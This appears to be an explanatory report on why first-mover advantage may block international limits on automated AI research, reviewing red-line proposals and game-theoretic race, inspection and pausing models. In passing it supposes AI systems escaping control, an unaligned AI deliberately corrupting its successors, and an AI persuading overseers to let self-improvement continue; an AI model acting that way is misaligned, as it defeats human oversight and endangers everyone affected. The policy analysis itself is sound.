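# First-mover incentives as an obstacle to agreed limits on automated AI research

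## Limits on automated AI research and why states might refuse them

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems, with little human involvement. AI companies already use their own models for much of this work. Since 2024, scientists, campaign groups and some company heads have asked governments for an international limit on how far this automation may go. Such a limit would have to bind the states that lead in AI, above all the United States and China, at a point where a small lead might grow into lasting superiority. Some observers therefore expect it to be the hardest AI limit to agree on, while others expect it to be the easiest because every state has reason to fear a technology that its own makers cannot control.

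### Which work AI systems can take over

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it works and divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computers and oversee the training run, in which the model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

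Coding is the most automated part of AI research. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Running experiments is easy to automate once a person has set the goal and the measure of success. For instance, a model asked to speed up a training program can rewrite the code, time it, check that it still works and repeat the process. Choosing research directions has been the slowest part to automate. In a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

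Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both for a system that edits its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres rather than a single program, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory can therefore automate more and more of its work without anyone having shown that a sustained loop is running.

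Self-improvement is "full" when it needs no human work. Much of the difficulty of drawing a limit lies in the wide range between AI help with coding and that end point. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether the term still applies if AI does everything except supply its own hardware, or if people approve each step. He worries that approval could become a formality, with people losing track of the process and letting it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a bail hearing in which the judge sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a system that knows more than they do.

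The loop can also work in several ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists better code and designs, better training data, and groups of AI agents that divide the work and specialise. A rule that covered only writing code would not restrict the other two.

### The wording of the proposed limits

Most proposals set a red line, which is a level of capability that parties agree not to exceed or a kind of use they agree to avoid. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that crossing the line should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

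The best-known wording of such a limit comes from the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' report, names the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those who attended. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposal covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

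The sentence requires people both to approve and to assist, so a process that ran without human help after a manager approved it would break the limit. A laboratory where people choose the problems and AI agents do the rest probably would not. The participants also wrote that no system should be "able to" do this, so the limit applies to what a system can do, even if it has not done it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, restate the limit as a rule against AI that improves "itself or other AI systems". This is somewhat wider, since it covers an AI that tunes a weaker model, which the original does not clearly cover. They also note that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

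To enforce the limits, the Beijing participants wanted governments to register models and training runs above a set size or capability, and to make access to world markets depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the line.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations, according to a press release from CeSIA (2025), the French Center for AI Safety, which runs the campaign with The Future Society. The *Global Call* urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signed text contains no line on self-improvement, but the organisers' answers to common questions include, as an example, a prohibition on developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly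 improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is looser than the Beijing wording because it requires human authorization but not assistance, and because it covers only significant improvements. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, has nevertheless defended a line on self-improvement as a way to stop the precursors of more dangerous systems.

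A year later the campaigners made limits on self-improvement their main demand. On 24 September 2026, *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The three organisations objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent parties verify. Under their proposal, an authority with legal powers would make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, attributes a very similar request to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief.

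The September statement doesn't specify the level of the threshold or a test for "safely", and agreeing on a test will be hard. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event of the nonprofit FAR.AI that was asked to list concrete conditions for going ahead with self-improvement. One person withdrew because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human good. Conitzer attributes this to their having quite different outcomes in mind. A precise threshold has a drawback too. One researcher, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), told the surveyors Field, Douglas and Krueger that the more concrete the red line, the looser its connection to the danger that prompted it.

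### Ban, threshold, speed limit and pause

These proposals differ in form as well as in scope, and the form affects what a state would have to give up.

- A ban forbids an activity with no date on which the prohibition lapses. The Beijing line is a conditional ban, since it forbids self-improvement only where human approval and assistance are missing.
- A threshold is a defined level at which duties begin. Below it parties work freely; at it they must stop, report or prove safety. Clymer and colleagues place one at the point where a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. They place another where agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of leading training runs and the help of a handful of people with generic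 technical skills. They offer both as aids to discussion, without binding force.
- A speed limit permits the activity but caps its rate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits in law to prevent full self-improvement. Anthropic, which he heads, has adopted a short one: Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise not to use a new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training. For the law Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes.
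- A pause stops the activity for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The global moratorium on frontier AI in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* would be one, and would reach well beyond automated research.

The September 2026 statement combines two of these forms, because its threshold would apply only until self-improvement can be done safely. Pacing is a broader term for deliberately slowing, but not stopping, improvement in the best AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei treats pacing and speed limits on self-improvement as separate principles. Häggström thinks slowing down is far from enough and wants development to stop.

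Whether states would agree to limits on automated AI research depends on the form of the limit, and a government could refuse one form and accept another. A ban takes away a state's chance to win the race, while a short waiting period only delays it. A threshold lets rivals keep racing until they reach it, and the state that gets there first is then in the best position to exceed it. A pause keeps every state near its present rank, which suits the leader better than the states behind it.

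### Two opposing predictions

The prediction that states will refuse limits on automated AI research rests on first-mover advantage, the gain a state expects from reaching a capability before its rivals. Rivals catch up in many technologies, but automated research could produce a compounding lead, one that widens because the leader's better AI speeds up its own research. At the extreme, the lead could become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A state that thinks it can reach this point has a motive to break any limit, and a state that fears a rival will reach it has nearly the same motive. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, though both would rather see the deal kept than broken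 by both. On this view, limits on automated research are the hardest AI rule to agree on because no other would require a state to give up so much. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described part of this mechanism, writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The opposite prediction starts from loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A government gains nothing from winning a race if it cannot control the winning system, and it could suffer as badly from a rival's failure as from its own. If leaders see this, they face something closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to keep the deal if it is confident the other will, and to break it otherwise. No state then has to give up something it still wants,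 and the obstacle is mistrust, which inspection and reassurance can reduce. The organisers of the Global Call similarly argue that red lines are the lowest common denominator for states, because even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. That shared danger may be greatest in automated research, so by this argument a limit on it should be the easiest to agree on.

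### The facts that decide between them

The same reasoning can lead to either prediction, depending on the facts assumed. In Conitzer's two-player model, each side does best to go ahead unless the expected damage rises enough, relative to the gain, that each does best to hold back.

Even specialists are unsure how much a state would gain by automating AI research first. Conitzer notes that the process might fizzle out and leave only somewhat better AI. If it takes off, people imagine outcomes ranging from a much stronger version of today's systems, confined to computers, to machines that run factories of robots, to an intelligence whose reasoning humans cannot follow. Anthropic adds that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the process. A lead of a few months would matter little if progress soon stalled but a great deal if it compounded. Even a large research lead gives a state power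 over others only if someone can turn it into military or economic strength.

Whether states accept limits depends as much on how far they share the danger as on how great it is. Faster progress could outrun safety research and society's ability to respond, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the possibility that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, deliberately corrupts every system that comes after it. Such harm could reach everyone, whoever started the process. But a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may think the danger comes mainly from the rival's research, in which case fear of losing control of AI gives it a reason to speed up its own.

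A violation might also go unnoticed. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, would have to cover work done inside companies, often long before they release a product. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British government institutes that test AI had no mechanism for tracking models in internal use. Inspectors would also have to find a violation within the breakout time, the period between its start and the point at which others can no longer undo its effect. If self-improvement is fast, that period is short.

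Finally, leaders act on their beliefs about automated AI research, and those beliefs may be wrong. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found specialists divided on whether runaway improvement is possible, so governments can find expert support for quite different policies. A president who expects a rival to go ahead regardless may see no point in holding back, even if both would rather stop. Another who thinks runaway improvement is hype might sign a limit readily, seeing little to give up, or might not bother with one.

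## Game theory: when breaking a shared limit pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can show whether a state gains by breaking a limit on automated AI research, given the size of the prize, the danger of catastrophe and the chance of being caught. A small example with two states covers the main possibilities. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

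Each state either restrains automated research or goes ahead with it. If both restrain it, each gets 50. A state that automates alone wins and gets 100, while its rival gets 20. If both automate, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, which is worth 60 on average. Automation can also end in a catastrophe that leaves both states with 0. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state automates and r if both do. A race may be more dangerous than a lone programme because either programme can fail and both states may drop precautions to get ahead.

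### Four games from the same prizes

Catastrophe, which gives both states a payoff of zero, has probability q if one state automates and r if both race. A lone automator can therefore expect 100 × (1 − q), its restrained rival 20 × (1 − q), and each state in a race 60 × (1 − r). Different values of q and r produce quite different games.

| q | r | Automate alone | Both restrain | Both automate | Restrain alone | Result |
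|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 50 | 54 | 18 | Both prefer racing to a deal |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 | 50 | 48 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 40 | 50 | 18 | 8 | Stag hunt |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 40 | 50 | 6 | 8 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

When both risks are 10%, neither state wants a deal, because each expects more from a race (54) than from a deal (50). If the risk from a race rises to 20%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather keep a deal than race, but each gains 40 by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. A state that expects its rival to cheat also does better to automate, because it can expect 48 if it does and 18 if it doesn't.

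If the risk is 60% when one state automates and 70% when both do, a state gets 40 by cheating on a restrained rival and 50 by keeping the deal, so neither wants to break a deal it trusts. But a state that expects its rival to automate will still race, because racing brings 18 and holding back brings 8. This is a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that real states face this kind of trust problem. If the risk of a race reaches 90%, trust no longer matters, because joining the race brings 6 and staying out brings 8. A state should then hold back even if its rival does not.

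With these prizes, both states want a deal if a race carries a risk above about 17%. But without inspection, they keep the deal only if a lone programme carries a risk above 50%. A government can therefore believe that AI is dangerous, sincerely want a limit and still gain by cheating on it.

The 50% figure also depends on how bad catastrophe is. In the example, it is only somewhat worse than losing the race (a payoff of 0 against 20). If each state valued catastrophe at −100, cheating would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 25%.

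### How likely detection has to be

Inspection can make cheating unattractive even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the only penalty for a violator caught by inspectors is that its rival starts automating too. The violator then gets 48 from the race instead of 90 from winning alone. If the probability of detection is d, cheating brings 48d + 90(1 − d) on average, while keeping the deal brings 50. Cheating has no advantage when d is at least (90 − 50)/(90 − 48), or about 95%.

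The required detection chance is so high because the punishment for cheating is a race, which is worth only 2 less than the deal. A smaller prize or an extra penalty would lower the required chance a lot. If the winner gets 70 instead of 100, whether it automated alone or won a race, undetected cheating brings 63 and a race brings 36, so the required chance falls to (63 − 50)/(63 − 36), or about 48%. If the prize stays at 100 but other countries impose trade sanctions that reduce a violator's payoff by 40, it falls to about 49%.

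All this assumes that inspectors catch the violator early enough for the race to be even, and whether they could is a technical question. If they catch it late, it keeps its head start. In the original example, once the head start gives the violator more than a 53% chance of winning, the race is worth more to it than the deal. Even certain detection then won't deter cheating unless it brings a further penalty.

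### Why repeated play may not help

Players who meet repeatedly can often escape a prisoner's dilemma. Each can threaten to stop cooperating for good after the first violation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. If the payoffs above were yearly income, a state that cheated would gain 40 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year, because its rival would race permanently. A state that cared enough about the distant future would therefore keep the deal.

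The threat of punishment deters cheating only if it can be carried out later. When players know which round is the last, both cheat in it because neither can be punished afterward. Since both will cheat in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A decisive strategic advantage would have a similar effect, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. States may trade and negotiate for decades and still face a single decision about automated research in which past cooperation gives little protection.

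*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy institute RAND, models this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival.

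If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With prizes of 100 and 20 and an x of 25%, for example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is below 20 and a coordination game when it is above 20.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In the meantime the countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which can give them a reason to keep a deal. They can expect 99 years of these returns if AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, but only one year if the chance is 50%. When AGI seems distant, a grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two hurried ones. When AGI seems close, the final prize outweighs the ordinary returns.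 A limit on automated research should therefore be easier to keep if states agree to it early, before they think the research is about to succeed.

The model makes three important simplifying assumptions. Both countries see the same risks, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Because of the third, a country that expects its rival to accelerate always accelerates too, so the model rules out a game in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author (Root, 2026), lets shared risks accumulate over a series of games between the United States and China, and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

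### Trading safety for speed

In the worked example, a state either restrains its research or doesn't. Real developers who go ahead can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work starts from its model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad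 as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three levels of information about the teams' capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of 0 when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everybody knows every team's capability.

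More knowledge raises the danger here because teams can tell when cutting corners on safety will benefit them. If capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak as well. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether taking risks would help them, and in this case they take none.

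Less hostility makes the race safer. Halving enmity in the same example cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and five fully hostile teams would face a risk of 67%. Public information sometimes lowers the risk instead. If enmity is one half and the maximum capability is 1, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information.

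The information in the model concerns how capable the rivals are, whereas someone inspecting AI laboratories mainly wants to know whether they are keeping a promise. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they could not respond to a violation even if they saw it. For these reasons, the result is not an argument against inspections. Still, an inspection that reveals how close a rival is could encourage a government to hurry, so a treaty might do better to report compliance without publishing each side's progress.

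*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the better performer always wins. In its model, two states differ in performance, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65% chance when it is 6. When decisiveness is very high, the better performer wins almost every time.

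Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In a high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability but sacrifice safety when they learn they are close, and the second effect is stronger at high decisiveness. The model of Armstrong and his co-authors thus describes an extreme case of decisiveness.

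Two episodes from 1957 illustrate the difference. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, the United States saw that it had a close rival and sped up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority. With missiles, the Soviet leadership exaggerated its progress without offering proof. American planners feared they were far behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

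Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, since they partly benefit its rival and the rival's carelessness may undo them. When the two states affect safety equally and enmity is complete, states that know nothing about capabilities may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner's tests could cause a disaster. This is relevant to automated AI research because the state that is behind might also lose control of its systems.

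Automated research could make a race more decisive if leads reliably compounded. Public knowledge that two rivals were nearly level would then be especially dangerous. As long as the results of automation remain hard to predict, states in the same model have less reason to gamble and more reason to be open about their capabilities.

### Buying restraint with knowledge

A leading state can also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps share that technology and checks that recipients do not build weapons.

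In the model, one state starts ahead of the other in basic AI knowledge. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, which may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and permanently rewards the winner. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the state behind does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

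Stafford and Trager find that when basic AI brings modest benefits, a large gap makes a deal easier, because a state with no hope of winning has little to give up. When the benefits are larger, the state behind would keep researching for their sake, however slim its chance of winning, and a leader far ahead may see no reason to share. A deal then needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, a gap of two discoveries works. With a gap of one, the state behind prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader refuses to share.

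Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. In that example, losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because defeat is no longer bad enough to justify sharing. This is an exception to the general argument that a bigger first-mover advantage makes agreement harder. A bigger prize makes racing more tempting for the state that is behind, but it also gives the leader a reason to share in exchange for that state's restraint.

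Sharing knowledge can make a deal possible when cash can't. If the leader paid cash and shared nothing, the gap would grow until the other state was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. The state behind can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps that state close enough to resume the race, so it remains a threat. In other cases, only cash makes a deal possible.

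Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can hide its work. If the lagging state can research in secret, the bargain sometimes collapses, but it can survive without any monitoring when transformative AI is probably far away or accidents are likely or costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule, with one piece of knowledge due from the leader every few periods. This deal may break down through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new looks the same as one that is cheating.

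A bargain that offers the state that is behind a share of AI's ordinary benefits restrains only that state. The leader continues its research and reaches transformative AI first, so the other state must accept permanent second place. It's hard to imagine China or the United States accepting this if it thought the leader could then dominate it. A limit that bound both states would need a different arrangement.

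*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model of when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, if the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Models of pausing and pacing

Several models from 2026 deal directly with the choice between slowing down and racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant fields. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, it allows catastrophe to be far worse than a rival's victory.

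Two states may both race, both pause, face a stag hunt, or end up in what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, where the leader pauses while the trailing state races to overtake it. Which of these happens depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the technology and the harm a catastrophe would cause.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about who would win. Their formulas then imply that both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is only half as large, mutual restraint becomes possible at about 0.3 instead of 1.6.

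If catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, evenly matched states face a stag hunt, so a trusted deal could hold. But if one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 in speed that a state gains by racing, the leader prefers to pause and the state behind prefers to race. The leader already expects to win and would rather do so safely, while its rival will probably lose unless it takes the risk of racing. An agreement might therefore need to offer more to the state behind, even though the leader seems to have more to give up.

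The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers, and the states choose only once. A pause in this model means continuing carefully, since one state still wins in the end without any risk of catastrophe. A moratorium that prevented both states from winning would have different payoffs.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any moment. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate, slower than the top speed of AI development. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

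In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half the top speed of development. Pacing, in which both firms keep their progress level with safety, can't last if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable. Above 1, pacing remains stable but an unconditional race does not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, making pacing easier.

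The firms can sustain pacing in the middle range because each sees at once when the other speeds up. A firm that cheats can't get far ahead before its rival responds, so it doesn't get the large gain that tempts states in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that speeds up in secret gains a lead proportional to the delay and keeps it when the race begins. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below some maximum.

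Raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable inspection delay about seven times as long, given the rates above, a discount rate of 3, and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety. States that fear automated research more could therefore accept slower inspection. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, no inspection is fast enough, because both firms would rather race.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite level of technology. If they find out slowly, a firm gains little by stopping first, and a race in which neither ever stops can become stable, even though it is certain to end in disaster. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop at all. When this doubt is strong, every equilibrium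 ends in disaster.

Better detection can make things worse at first. When trust is at an intermediate level, faster news means a firm loses little by waiting until its rival has stopped. Both firms may then wait, and an equilibrium in which both stopped at once disappears. It returns when detection becomes faster still. A partly built inspection system could therefore weaken a limit on research, at least where stopping is permanent and each side wants to go second.

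Competition can also push firms to race toward AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens above a critical market size. A race among states therefore does not prove that their leaders expect to benefit from it.

### How a compounding lead would change the results

These models mostly assume that the speed of research does not depend on how good the AI already is. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that is ahead has the same chance of a discovery in each period as a state that is behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms have the same top speed throughout. If leads compounded, the advantage from a secret violation would grow more than in proportion to the delay in detecting it, so inspectors would have less time to find it. A state that had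 fallen behind would also find it harder to resume the race, which would weaken the threat that sustains a knowledge-sharing bargain.

A compounding lead would also raise the prize. In the worked example, a state that automates alone for a prize of 100 gains by cheating as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 50%. A prize of 200 raises that threshold to 75%, and a prize of 1,000 raises it to 95%. If the danger stayed the same, a large enough prize would tempt a state to break almost any agreement.

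But racing may increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that very fast AI progress would make a state more likely to lose control of its systems, and so lose any decisive strategic advantage. They therefore lower their estimate of what a state gains by racing alone, but only modestly. In the example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would have to halve to cancel out a doubling of the prize. A smaller fall would be enough if states considered catastrophe much worse than losing the race.

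## The argument that shared fear of losing control favours agreement

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, advocates of racing argue that if their side does not build the most powerful AI, the other side will, and that this would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that this reasoning defeats itself, because if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race would threaten the survival of every state that joined it. Rivals who understood the danger should therefore want a deal. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a similar programme for AI.

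### Why a race would endanger the winner too

Katzke and Futerman adopt, without defending them, two assumptions that the case for racing needs. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. To provide that advantage, superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and it would have to overcome their nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that governments are rational, know what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first.

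These assumptions make war more likely. A nuclear state deters attack because it can retaliate. If a rival's superintelligence would remove that ability, the state has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes that it hopes to keep limited. American advocates have given rivals grounds for worry. Amodei, for example, has written of an "eternal 1991". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* explains this as a permanent version of the supremacy America had after the Soviet collapse.

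The builder could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand the threat, but then they would not be racing and it would not need to beat them. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then they would have to be close behind, which would leave no time for safety. If foreign spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, their governments have more reason to attack.

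A project that survived all this could still end with its builder losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control, though they do not estimate how likely that is. Such a system would probably also come from very fast progress, for example through automated AI research, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the result.

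Even a controllable superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. This would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose the democracy it was racing to protect, even if it beat China.

Some of these dangers support an agreement better than others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that states would soon go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence won't fear losing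 control of it either, so their disbelief removes a reason for a deal as well as a reason for war. The danger at home may not deter a leader who expects to be in charge.

The argument also depends heavily on states wanting survival rather than dominance. In the two-state example, cheating was the better choice unless a lone programme carried a risk of catastrophe above 50%. A state that mainly wanted to be safe would value winning less. If it valued winning at 60 instead of 100, a 17% risk would be enough to make it keep the deal. A state that wanted to rule others would keep the deal only if the risk were much higher.

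If both states are cautious, they are in a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion, but only after raising the value of mutual restraint to reflect the extra safety that deterrence and cooperation would bring.

### A weapon that destroys its owner

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the stronger claim that nobody can win the race. Its Technical Governance Team cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls superintelligence "self-destructive" and contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents.

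A nuclear state is in danger mainly because its enemies can strike back, whereas a state that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be in danger even if it had no enemies. Leaders who believed this would not need a threat of retaliation to make them stop developing one.

But holding back gives less protection than it does with nuclear weapons. A state that does not launch a nuclear attack can hope that its enemy won't either and that both will survive, whereas one that gives up superintelligence may still perish if another state builds it. The danger is also harder to demonstrate, because everyone can see what a nuclear explosion does, but leaders have no experience of superintelligence and must rely on experts who disagree. MIRI's version therefore gives states the best reason to agree, but only if they accept its much more disputed premise.

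### What fear does once a race has begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not stop a race. In his model, the first state to deploy AGI takes the whole prize if the AGI works, and both states suffer equally if it fails.

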